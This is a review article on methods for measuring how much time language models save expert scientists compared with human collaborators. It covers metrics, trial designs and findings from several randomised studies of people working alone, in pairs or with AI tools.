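# Measuring How Much Time Language Models Save Expert Scientists, Compared With a Human Collaborator

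## What does it mean to say that a language model saves an expert time?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It can answer questions and write prose and software, and recent versions can work through long tasks on a computer by themselves. Scientists and designers use them to read literature, analyse data and write code, and many feel that the work goes faster. Researchers who try to measure the effect borrow most of their methods from medicine, economics and psychology.

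A language model saves an expert time if the work takes less time with the model than it would have taken without it. Nobody can measure both times for the same person on the same task, because an expert who has solved a problem once cannot approach it fresh again. Every figure for time saved therefore relies on an estimate of the time without the model.

### Time saving and speed-up

Two numbers express the same change. The *time saving* is the share of the baseline time that the expert no longer needs, and the *speed-up* is the baseline time divided by the new time. If T₀ is the baseline time and T₁ the new time, then

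- time saving = 1 − T₁/T₀
- speed-up = T₀/T₁ = 1/(1 − time saving)

For a task with a baseline of 10 hours, the conversion looks like this:

| New time | Time saving | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9 hours | −19% | 0.84 |
| 9 hours | 10% | 1.11 |
| 5 hours | 50% | 2 |
| 2 hours | 80% | 5 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 10 |

When speed-ups are large, differences between them exaggerate the difference in time saved. Doubling the speed-up on a ten-hour task from 5 to 10 saves only one more hour.

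The first row corresponds to a real result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and they could use AI tools on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. The tools were those of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

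That figure is a percentage change in time, which the paper loosely calls "speedup" or "slowdown", although a footnote acknowledges that those words properly refer to rates. This loose usage is common and confusing. When METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation that ran the trial, reported on a follow-up with late-2025 tools, it gave a "speedup" of −18% for ten of the original developers. This means that tasks took 18% less time, a speed-up of 1.22 in the sense used here. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown applies to the tools tested in the original trial, not necessarily to later ones.

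### Elapsed time, active time and person-hours

*Elapsed time* is the clock time from the start of a task until the finished work is accepted. *Active time* is the part of elapsed time that the expert spends attending to the task. *Person-hours* are the total hours worked by everyone involved.

Suppose a biologist has a data set that would take her three hours to clean by hand. At nine o'clock she spends ten minutes instructing an agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own. She then teaches a class, and afterward spends twenty minutes checking the result before accepting it at noon. Her active time falls from three hours to 30 minutes, a saving of 83%, but the elapsed time is still three hours.

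Real trials have the same ambiguity. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) timed five evaluators as they reran the code of 20 published papers to see whether it gave the published results. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one (GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex tool), a time saving of 53%. But in 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started it. An evaluator who did something else while waiting would have saved far more than 53% of their active time.

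Developers in METR's follow-up did this, and some then found it hard to report how long a task had taken. One workaround is to reconstruct active time from logs. METR (2026) did so for seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It counted each ten-minute window once if the person had typed at least one message to the coding agent Claude Code, even if several agents were running. This rule is crude because it counts a single typed line as ten minutes and would miss half an hour spent reading without typing.

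Waiting for responses and checking them can also use up the time a model saves. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how models helped settle a question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Its log for verification alone lists 21 timed responses totaling about twelve and a half hours. The human effort mostly moved from producing arguments to checking them, so a count of active time has to include the checking.

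Person-hours matter once a second person joins in. If a task would take one researcher ten hours, and two researchers working side by side finish it in six, they save 40% of the elapsed time but spend twelve person-hours.

### Compared with what?

An expert can work alone, with a human collaborator, with a model, or with both, and a model can also work without the expert. Suppose a task takes the expert 10 hours of elapsed time alone, 7 with a colleague, 6 with a model, and 5.5 with both. The time the model saves depends on which conditions are compared. It saves 4 hours compared with working alone, 1 hour if it replaces the colleague, and 1.5 hours if the expert uses it while also working with the colleague.

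| Comparison | Question it answers | Saving in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, or with a model | Does the model help an expert who has no other help? | 40% |
| Alone, or with a colleague | What is a colleague's help worth? | 30% |
| With a colleague, or with a model | Does the model save more time than the colleague? | 14% |
| With a colleague, or with both | Does the model still help a working pair? | 21% |
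| With a model, or with both | Is the colleague still worth having? | 8% |
| Alone, or model alone | Could the model do the expert's job? | – |
| Model alone, or expert with model | Does the expert improve on what the model does by itself? | – |

Most published figures belong in the top row. They use a *work-alone baseline*, which normally includes ordinary web search. For example, Nadgir and colleagues let their evaluators use Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow but no generative AI.

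For much scientific work, this is not the realistic alternative. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) gives the simple example of a domain expert working alongside a programmer. If the expert now writes the code with a model's help, the model should be compared with the programmer. That comparison requires a *human collaborator baseline*, which is the time the expert needs when another person helps with the same task.

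*Stable Menus of Public Goods* (Fish, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind. As a first-year PhD student, Fish had joined two senior researchers on a problem in mathematical economics. She later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the unpublished manuscript the two had written before she arrived, and compared its progress with what the three of them had achieved. She judged the model slightly less effective than she had been, though she calls her advantage fragile. The comparison covers one problem and one student, who was also the judge. It measured the strength of the theorems, so it doesn't show which helper would have saved the senior researchers more time.

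People working with a model can do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, so whether the result counts as a success depends on the comparison. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, cites a task on which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. It also reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

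### Trials and uplift

A *randomised trial* lets chance decide who works with the model, or which tasks a person does with it. When people choose for themselves, they use a model where they expect it to help, so comparing assisted and unassisted work mixes the model's effect with their choice of tasks. In the simplest design, one group gets the tool and a control group does not. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), the tool was Figma Make, which turns written prompts into designs. Completion times were 20% shorter with it when every task had equal weight.

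In a *crossover design*, each participant works under more than one condition, on different tasks in random order, so a naturally fast worker affects the results for each condition. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a crossover study in which thirteen clinical research coordinators each extracted data from one trial protocol with a spreadsheet that an AI system had already filled in, and from another protocol with an empty spreadsheet. With the AI system, the median time fell from 150 minutes to 90, a saving of 40%, while the mean fell from about 168 minutes to about 121, a saving of 28%. Even in a crossover design, the estimated saving depends on which average the researchers use.

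*Uplift* is the improvement in speed, success or quality that results from giving people access to a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against the word because it presupposes an improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The objection is fair, since Becker and colleagues measured a 19% slowdown. That figure is the effect of access to AI tools, which may differ from the effect of using them, because the developers could ignore the tools on any task where they expected no benefit.

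### Speed and value

Suppose a scientist asks a coding agent for an interactive dashboard of her data and gets a polished one in an hour. Building it by hand would have taken her 20 hours, so the speed-up is 20-fold. But without the agent, she would never have built a dashboard. She would have drawn two plots in half an hour, and the project would have been hardly any worse. Compared with what she would have done otherwise, using the agent took her half an hour longer.

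METR gives a dashboard of this sort as an example in the report on its 2026 survey of technical workers. Respondents estimated a median speed-up of 3 times, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. *Value gain*, the increase in the worth of what a person produces, differs from speed-up because people change what they work on once some tasks become quick. METR calls work that somebody does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

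An example from METR (2026) shows how much the measures can differ. An engineer has eight hours a day for documents and code changes. A document takes one hour. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each. This yields 4 documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, and 4 of each with it.

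- *Old tasks.* The old day's output took 8 hours and would now take 4.8, a speed-up of 1.67.
- *New tasks.* The new day's output takes 8 hours and would once have taken 24, a speed-up of 3.
- *Value.* The worth of the day's output rises from about 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times.

The value gain lies between the two speed-ups. METR shows that this holds generally for people who divide their time to get the most out of it and correctly judge where AI helps them. For people who misjudge where it helps, the value gain can fall outside that range.

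A speed-up on part of a job needs the same care, because the overall speed-up depends on whether the hours are counted before or after the agent arrived. Suppose a researcher now spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at a speed-up of 4, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without the agent, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. But if the researcher spent four hours a day coding before the agent arrived, the work of that 8-hour day now takes 5 hours, and the speed-up is 1.6. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the formula for this second case, 1/((1 − s) + s/β), where s is the share of time spent on the affected tasks before the agent arrived and β is the speed-up on them. This is the lowest gain in output that a sensible worker should see. The highest is β, which would require that more of the fast work could fully replace the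 slow work.

Counts of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that this would more than double a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code is still worth as much as it was.

Measuring speed can also understate the benefit, because it misses cases where a model makes possible an analysis that changes the project and that the scientist could never have done otherwise.

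### Why benchmark scores and novices' results do not settle it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers score a model's answers, usually automatically. It involves no expert and no baseline, and often doesn't measure time. The agent that Nadgir and colleagues gave their evaluators had scored 97.4% on a benchmark of 39 similar tasks, but nobody could have worked out the factor of 2.11 from that score. The time an expert saves depends on how long it takes to state the problem, notice a wrong answer and repair it. A rare failure that wastes an afternoon can cancel out the time saved by many quick successes.

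Differences between models also shrink when people use them. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average when each model answered alone, but by less than 10 when people worked through the questions with them. A model's accuracy when answering alone correlated only weakly (about 0.26) with how much it improved a user's answer to a given question.

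Studies of AI at work generally find larger gains among less experienced or weaker workers than among their stronger colleagues. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a study of customer support in which novice and lower-skilled agents resolved 30–34% more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced agents gained little. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey, found that time savings were 1.92 percentage points lower among workers with twenty more years of experience.

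Novices can save more time than experts partly because their work takes longer to begin with. Suppose anyone needs two hours to get an answer from a model and check it. A novice who would have needed ten hours without the model saves 80% of that time, an expert who would have needed two and a half hours saves 20%, and an expert who would have needed an hour and forty minutes loses 20 minutes. *Verified, not generated* (2026) adds that, in the studies it reviews where AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users, the AI supplied knowledge the weaker users lacked or its output was reliably good.

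Neither condition is safe to assume in research, and the pattern can reverse. In a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices did not complete substantially more of the complex procedures with models that had done well on benchmarks. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* predicts that in theoretical physics and advanced mathematical modelling, specialists will benefit most, because a model can propose candidate solutions but telling which are good takes deep expertise. The time a model saves a novice is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the time it saves an expert.

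## What does a human collaborator baseline add, and how is it built?

If experts using a model are compared only with experts working alone, the model can get credit for gains that any competent helper would have brought. An expert with a helper can hand over part of the task, has to put the problem into words, and has a second check on mistakes. If a chemist finishes an analysis in six hours with a model instead of ten without one, a second chemist might also have saved some of those four hours, but only a trial that includes the second chemist can measure how many.

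*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, shows how much a human collaborator baseline can matter. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions). Evaluators who did not know the conditions scored the results. Compared with people working alone without the tool, people working alone with it scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and pairs without it scored 0.24 higher. A trial with only the work-alone baseline would have measured the tool's gain but missed that a colleague provided about two-thirds as much. These are gains in quality, but the same can happen with hours saved.

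Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that control conditions ranged from basic web search to access to human experts. The interviewees wanted researchers to state which tool or way of working the model displaces. If it displaces a colleague's help, the control condition needs to include help from a realistic colleague.

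### Choosing and preparing the partner

Saying that a model is "faster than a human collaborator" means little unless the researchers say who the collaborator was, because different collaborators help in different ways. A peer can share the work and check it, while a specialist from another field supplies knowledge the expert lacks. An assistant or a student takes over routine parts, though the student may also need teaching. A model could easily be faster than the student and slower than the specialist on the same task.

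At Procter & Gamble, every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, because the company's early product work usually happens in small mixed teams. Among employees who regularly developed new products, pairs scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but among those less familiar with such work, the difference was only 0.02. The tool raised the scores of people working alone by 0.43 in the first group and 0.32 in the second, so it added 0.12 more than a human partner in the first and 0.30 more in the second. The estimates are imprecise, but they illustrate an obvious objection to the method, which is that the model looks better when the human partner is weak.

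A useful human baseline requires good partners who are properly prepared. For example, *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and experts choose experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. It paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. During that time they saw only a high-level summary of the problem. Without such preparation, a human partner may spend the first hours of a trial on background reading that a model doesn't need.

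*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, required its human experts to have a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. It paid them $200 per finished task, with a five-hour limit. It also used screenshots and compared their answers with model-written ones to check that they were not using AI. A collaborator trial needs the same check, because if the human partner secretly consults a model, scientists in both arms of the trial are getting a model's help.

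*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, requires at a minimum that a report state how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also describe how the researchers motivated the participants and how much time the participants actually spent. The reasoning is that people, like models, look less capable than they are when researchers do too little to bring out good performance.

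However, experts may cost too much to recruit. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. A scientific trial may have to use students for the same reason, but its result would then be about students rather than expert scientists.

The tasks need to be matched as well as the people. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), student teams wrote one-page research proposals with either a model or another person. The 70 proposals covered 20 research questions, but only one question had proposals from both kinds of team. Differences in question difficulty could therefore hide a real difference between the model and human partners, or produce a false one.

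### Waiting, talking and knowing who the partner is

A colleague may be busy teaching when a model would be available immediately, but most experiments remove this difference. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 online participants with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o, and had them produce advertisements for 40 minutes. Participants assigned a human partner queued until one arrived, while those assigned the agent went through a simulated queue of one to five seconds. At Procter & Gamble, both members of a pair attended the same one-day workshop, although the company's executives had said that difficulty finding time for joint meetings could lower the quality of its innovation work.

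Researchers should have both partners ready when they measure how much the partners' help is worth. To measure how long the work would take in an ordinary week, they would have to let the expert send a request and wait for an answer, and count the partners who never turn up. Ju and Aral excluded 83 sessions, 14% of their human pairs, because one partner had dropped out or run out of time. At Procter & Gamble, people whose partner was absent worked alone. Both decisions make sense in a study of collaboration, but they leave only reliable partners in the human arm.

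How partners communicate can also favour one side. In Ju and Aral's experiment, human and AI partners used the same chat window and shared workspace, and the AI agent could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement. But both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, while people working with the agent could submit without that step. Procter & Gamble's pairs talked over Microsoft Teams, as they normally would. Making two scientists type to each other when they would usually work at a whiteboard allows a cleaner comparison with a model, but it also slows the human partner down.

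Hiding whether the partner is a person or an AI rarely works. Ju and Aral did not tell participants until afterward, yet 94.5% of those working with the agent had recognised it. Only 57.4% of those working with a person believed their partner was human, while the rest suspected an AI or were undecided, so the secrecy mostly made people in human pairs unsure about their partners. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) also concealed the partner's identity, then revealed it and asked whether knowing it had changed the participant's view of the collaboration. Ju and Aral propose a cleaner test in which only some participants learn what their partner is.

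Experts who work with a partner for hours will almost certainly notice whether it is a human or a model. Their expectations may affect how hard they try and how much they check, and the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw no complete solution to this. Hiding the condition from those who judge the finished work helps a little. The problem is smaller in a trial meant to predict ordinary use, because scientists normally know whether they are talking to a model.

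### Counting both people's hours

Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to do a task alone. With a human partner, the task takes 6 hours of elapsed time; the expert works for all 6 and the partner for 5. With a model, the expert spends 7 hours, including time spent checking its output.

| | Alone | With a partner | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Expert's hours | 10 | 6 | 7 |
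| Partner's hours | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Person-hours | 10 | 11 | 7 |

The model is 17% slower than the partner by elapsed time (7/6 ≈ 1.17) but uses 36% fewer person-hours (1 − 7/11 ≈ 0.36). The expert finishes sooner with the partner, but the two of them together work an hour longer than the expert would have alone, because they have to brief each other and discuss the work.

Which number matters depends on what is scarce. If an hour of the partner's time costs w times as much as an hour of the expert's, and running the model costs as much as m hours of the expert's time, the partner is the cheaper choice only if

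6 + 5w < 7 + m

If the model costs almost nothing to run, the human partner is cheaper only when w, the partner's pay as a fraction of the expert's, is below 0.2. A student paid half as much as the expert would bring the cost to 8.5 expert-hours, against 7 with the model. The partner's advantage in elapsed time also disappears if the expert has to wait more than an hour for the partner to become free.

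Ju and Aral found the same pattern. Participants working with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than those in human pairs, but a human pair still produced more in total because it had two people.

### Crossing partner with model

The comparison so far doesn't show whether a model still helps people who already have a colleague. To test this, researchers can use four arms, in which people work alone, with a partner, with a model, or with both.

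In the example, the model saves 3 hours for an expert working alone. If it cut the pair's time from 6 hours to 5.5, it would save them only half an hour. Model and partner would then be *substitutes*, because each contributes much of what the other would have contributed anyway. If the model cut the pair's time from 6 hours to 2, it would save them 4 hours, and model and partner would be *complements*, each making the other more useful.

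Between these two cases lies a neutral result, in which the model helps the pair exactly as much as it helps the lone expert. Where that point lies depends on whether "as much" means hours or proportions. Let T₀ be the time alone, T_P the time with a partner, T_M the time with a model and T_PM the time with both. The neutral result is

- in hours: T_PM = T_P + T_M − T₀ = 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 hours
- in proportions: T_PM = T_P × T_M / T₀ = 6 × 7 / 10 = 4.2 hours

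A measured time of 3.6 hours would make model and partner substitutes if savings are compared in hours, but complements if they are compared as proportions. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale before they see the data. Proportions are usually better for durations because the same hour can't be saved twice. If a partner saved 6 of the 10 hours and a model saved 5, adding the savings would predict that the pair with the model takes minus one hour.

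*The Cybernetic Teammate* used all four arms, testing individuals and pairs with and without the tool. Compared with individuals without the tool, quality was 0.245 standard deviations higher for pairs without it, 0.373 higher for individuals with it, and 0.392 higher for pairs with it. The tool therefore raised quality by 0.373 for individuals but only 0.147 for pairs. From this the paper infers that about 40% of the individual gain came from help that pairs can also use, and about 60% from replacing what a teammate provides. It rightly calls this split indicative. If the gains from a partner and the tool simply added up, pairs with the tool would have scored 0.618 higher, which is 0.226 more than they did. The published standard errors imply a margin of about 0.33 either way on that shortfall, so the two gains may simply add up.

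The answer can also differ by outcome. Pairs with the tool were 9.2 percentage points more likely than people working alone without it to produce a solution in the top tenth. The increase was 3.7 points for pairs without the tool and 1.9 points for people working alone with it. The model and the colleague therefore looked more like complements for producing the best ideas, though this is again uncertain.

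A study that leaves out an arm can't make every comparison. Ju and Aral had nobody working alone, so they could compare the agent with a human partner but could not measure how much either one added. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared one person using a model with two people sharing a model and with two people who each had their own. This shows what a human partner adds when a model is already available, but the study had no human pair working without a model, so it can't show what the model added to the pair. The study also shows that researchers designing a "both" arm must choose whether to give the pair one model or each person their own.

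### Models in place of colleagues in scientific teams

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* looks for this kind of substitution outside the laboratory. Its theory treats the output of a research task as a function of the number of team members who contribute, n, and the capabilities a model gives each of them, C. The central assumption is that

∂²Y/∂n∂C < 0

or in words, the more capable the model, the less an additional colleague adds. This is the substitution case of the four-arm design, with output in place of time. Since every extra contributor also costs the team some coordination, the theory predicts that teams will put fewer people on each task, unless models reduce the cost of coordination by even more.

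A second mechanism in the paper is easier handovers. Models can explain code and summarise why an analyst made a certain choice, which helps one researcher pick up where another left off. If so, a model could save a pair some time that a person working alone never spends, which would make the model more of a complement to a human collaborator.

The evidence comes from 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025, each with a statement of which author did what. After adjusting for team size and field, the share of team members who helped develop the ideas and methods fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The share who contributed to writing fell by 2.7 points, and the share who helped carry out the research fell by 0.9 points. In a team of ten, the 2.6-point drop means about one fewer contributor to the ideas and methods in every four papers. Authors also took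 on a slightly narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with one another.

This fits the theory only in part. The paper predicted larger effects in coding and data analysis than in ideas, but participation in data work and coding had only stopped growing, and by 2025 was back at about its 2022 level. The statements also record only whether somebody contributed, so a colleague whose work fell from forty hours to two would still be counted the same way. Because ChatGPT became available to everyone at about the same time, there are no unaffected teams to compare against. The data are compatible with scientists using models in place of some of their colleagues' help, but they can't show that doing so saved anyone time.

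The changes were concentrated in newly formed teams. Where exactly the same authors had published together before, none of the six groups of tasks departed significantly from its earlier trend. The paper attributes this to such teams' settled habits about who does what, which take effort to change.

### Shared history, ideas and responsibility

Another objection to trials with assigned partners is that the partners lack those settled habits. Two people who have worked together for years need little briefing and know whose judgement to trust on which questions. Ju and Aral's participants were strangers recruited online, and most of the Procter & Gamble pairs barely knew each other. Such partners are a weaker baseline for a model than the collaborators in many laboratories.

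Researchers can avoid pairing strangers by recruiting existing pairs and randomly assigning each task either to the pair working together or to one of them working with a model. However, people who volunteer as a pair probably get on unusually well. Pairing strangers is also more realistic than it sounds. In the *PLOS ONE* data, about nine papers in ten came from teams whose exact list of authors had not published together before, although some of these teams included members who had. Experts can also be unfamiliar with the model they work with. The Procter & Gamble participants had little experience of prompting and got an hour of training.

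A more basic objection is that collaborators do more than speed things up. In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), Binz, Alaniz and colleagues had four groups of scientists debate the role of models in research. One group argued that working with a model is not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or doctoral student, who can also make mistakes. Another replied that science is a social process, and that nobody is accountable for the accuracy of a model's text. Models have improved enormously since then, but the second group's point was not only about their quality, since a human co-author can also put their name to a result and share the blame if it is wrong.

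A timed trial does capture part of that responsibility. An expert may accept a trusted colleague's half of the analysis after a brief look but feel obliged to check a model's half line by line, and the extra time counts against the model. The trial captures this difference only if the work in both arms must meet the same standard before timing ends.

A partner's ideas are harder to measure. A partner who points out after an hour that the team is asking the wrong question may be the most valuable person in the project, but in a trial with a fixed task that remark only adds time. Researchers can allow for this by leaving the approach open and having judges rate the results, as well as timing the work. At Procter & Gamble, where everyone first produced five ideas and then chose one to develop, pairs without the AI tool picked their best idea about 50% of the time, against roughly 37% for people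 who had it. A trial that recorded only completion times would have missed that difference. It would also miss that some of the five hours go into training a scientist when the partner is a doctoral student.

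## What happened when people worked with a model or with another person?

Two randomised experiments directly compare a model's help with another person's, though neither involved scientific research. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which people developed product ideas. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people made advertisements.

Two other studies do concern research, but their comparisons are less direct. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT to only some teams of social scientists, so the model was added to a team rather than replacing one of its members. Fish compared a model with a PhD student, but on a single mathematical problem.

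| Study | People | Task | Model and date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | 791 company professionals | Develop a product idea for their own business unit | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, May–July 2024 | Alone or in a pair, with or without the model |
| Ju and Aral | 2,234 US adults recruited online | Make advertisements for 40 minutes | GPT-4o, October 2024 | With a person or with the model |
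| Brodeur and colleagues | 288 researchers in 103 teams | Re-run published analyses and look for errors | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, February–November 2024 | Team without the model, team with it, or team led by it |
| Fish | One PhD student and two senior researchers | Prove new theorems | GPT-5.5 Pro, May 2026 | Student joins the senior researchers, or model works from their manuscript |

Only the last of these used a recent model. The others measured what models could do in 2024, when they were far weaker.

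### How long the work took

At Procter & Gamble, people working alone with the model spent 16.4% less time on the task than people working alone without it. Pairs with the model spent 12.7% less, and pairs without it took about as long as one person. These figures compare average times. An analysis of the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very long sessions, puts the savings at 31% for individuals and 27% for pairs. It implies the following typical times (geometric means):

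| | Alone | Pair | Alone with model | Pair with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed minutes | 25.5 | 26.5 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
| Person-minutes | 25.5 | 53 | 17.7 | 37 |

By this measure, a person with the model finished 33% sooner than a pair without it, and used 67% less working time in total. Given the published standard errors, the 33% could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Judges rated the quality of the proposals written with the model at least as highly as that of the pairs' proposals. The times appeared in an earlier version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The journal article of June 2026 leaves them out of its main text, so they deserve somewhat less weight than its quality results.

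The time saving is also hard to interpret because participants did not have to reach a set standard, and the company rewarded the best proposals, not the fastest. The times therefore partly reflect when people felt they had done enough. A model can make people feel this sooner by quickly producing a page that looks finished. Proposals by people working alone averaged about 890 words with the model and 380 without it, and in many of those written with the model, it produced more than three-quarters of the sentences.

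A colleague had little chance to save time in this experiment. The task took less than half an hour, and each pair worked on a single document while one member shared a screen. Two people can't easily write one page in half the time, whereas two chemists can split a week of measurements between them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a model would compare with a colleague on a long scientific task.

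Ju and Aral instead fixed the time and counted the output. Their totals work out to about 7.7 advertisements per human pair and 5.8 per person working with the AI agent.

| | Human pair | Person with AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in 40 minutes | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Elapsed minutes per advertisement | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Person-minutes per advertisement | 10.4 | 6.9 |

A person with the agent took 33% more elapsed time per advertisement than a human pair, but a third less working time. In both experiments, then, the model saved person-hours compared with a human partner, but the results for elapsed time differed. One likely reason is that the incentives were different. Ju and Aral's participants could win a $100 prize, and their chances rose with the number of good advertisements they submitted, so a pair had a reason to use its second member to work faster. Procter & Gamble's pairs had no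 such reason, and may have used the second member for discussion.

People working with the agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They spent more of their time telling the agent what to do and less of it writing. A larger share of the messages in human pairs were social or emotional. Human pairs that sent more of these messages tended to produce more advertisements, while people who sent more of them to the agent tended to produce fewer. These are only correlations, since nobody randomised how much people chatted, but they suggest that a trial shouldn't count friendly conversation between colleagues as a delay that a model would remove.

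Ju and Aral's experiment is the furthest of the four from expert science. The participants earned $9 each and did not need to know anything about advertising. The experiment was large, so the difference in output per person is fairly certain. People working with the agent produced about two more advertisements each, plus or minus about 0.4.

### Adding a model to a team

At Procter & Gamble, the model saved pairs nearly the same proportion of time as it saved individuals. It reduced the time pairs took by 30%, from 26.5 to 18.6 minutes, and the time individuals took by 31%, from 25.5 to 17.7 minutes. If the proportions had been exactly equal, pairs with the model would have taken 18.4 minutes. The uncertainty is about 20% either way, but there is no sign that having a colleague reduced the time the model saved. The model did seem to improve the quality of pairs' work less than that of individuals'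 work.

Brodeur and colleagues tested teams of researchers on a real scientific task and found no time saving. At seven one-day events in 2024, they randomly assigned participants, from master's students to professors, to teams of about three. Each team received a published paper from economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. The team had seven hours to reproduce the published numbers by re-running the code, look for coding errors, and propose two new checks on the paper's conclusions.

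Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 "AI-assisted" teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 "AI-led" teams had to rely on ChatGPT for the reasoning. The AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves, and could run code on their own computers only if ChatGPT had supplied it.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained the published numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
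| Average minutes to obtain them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good new checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams took 14% longer on average than teams without AI. Times varied so much between teams that the true effect could be anything from about 27% less time to 54% more, so the experiment rules out a very large saving from the 2024 models on this task, but not a moderate one. Times varied about twice as much among AI-assisted teams as among teams without AI, so the model may have helped some teams and slowed others down.

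The average times appear to cover only the teams that succeeded, which makes the AI-led teams look faster than they were. If every unsuccessful team is counted as having used the full seven hours, the averages become 102, 121 and 331 minutes. This adjustment is crude because teams could leave early, but it gives a better idea of how long someone would wait for a result.

A product proposal is mostly new text, which a model writes quickly. This work required little writing, which may be why a model didn't speed it up. To obtain the published numbers, a team mainly had to run existing code, and the organisers had already done this with only minor changes, such as correcting file paths. In addition, ChatGPT's built-in tool ran code in Python, while the papers' code was written for other statistical software, Stata or R.

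The experiment also can't show whether ChatGPT could have replaced a teammate, because nobody worked alone. Testing that would have required a fourth group, such as single researchers with ChatGPT. If one researcher with ChatGPT had taken 100 minutes, compared with 82 for a team of three, the task would have taken longer but saved more than two person-hours.

The AI-led result is the most out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o worked through a chat window, often lost track of long files, and needed people to carry out many of their suggestions. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had appeared by June 2026. In Nadgir and colleagues' trial that year, a GPT-5.4 agent usually re-ran a published paper's code by itself once a person had started the agent. The 37% success rate therefore reflects what a chatbot could do in 2024 when people were forbidden to correct it. Brodeur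 and colleagues call this rate a lower bound.

### What the clock missed

Suppose a doctor could re-run an analysis of patient data in about 90 minutes with help from either a colleague or a model. The colleague would notice that a faulty merge of two files had dropped a third of the patients, but the model would miss the error. Both would save the doctor the same amount of time, but with the model's help the doctor might publish a false result.

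In the reproducibility experiment, AI-assisted teams obtained the published numbers about as often as human-only teams, but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect a paper's conclusions. After adjustment for differences between teams and events, the gap was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have checked less carefully because they expected ChatGPT to do it, and that researchers in the human-only teams may have tried harder because their own skills were on show.

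This result is weaker than it first appears. The organisers had chosen papers with errors they already knew about, and the average team missed 85% of them. AI-assisted teams missed only about four percentage points more than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the human-only teams' advantage also came from teams using Stata. The experiment gives good reason to measure errors as well as time, but it doesn't show that access to a model generally makes researchers worse at finding errors.

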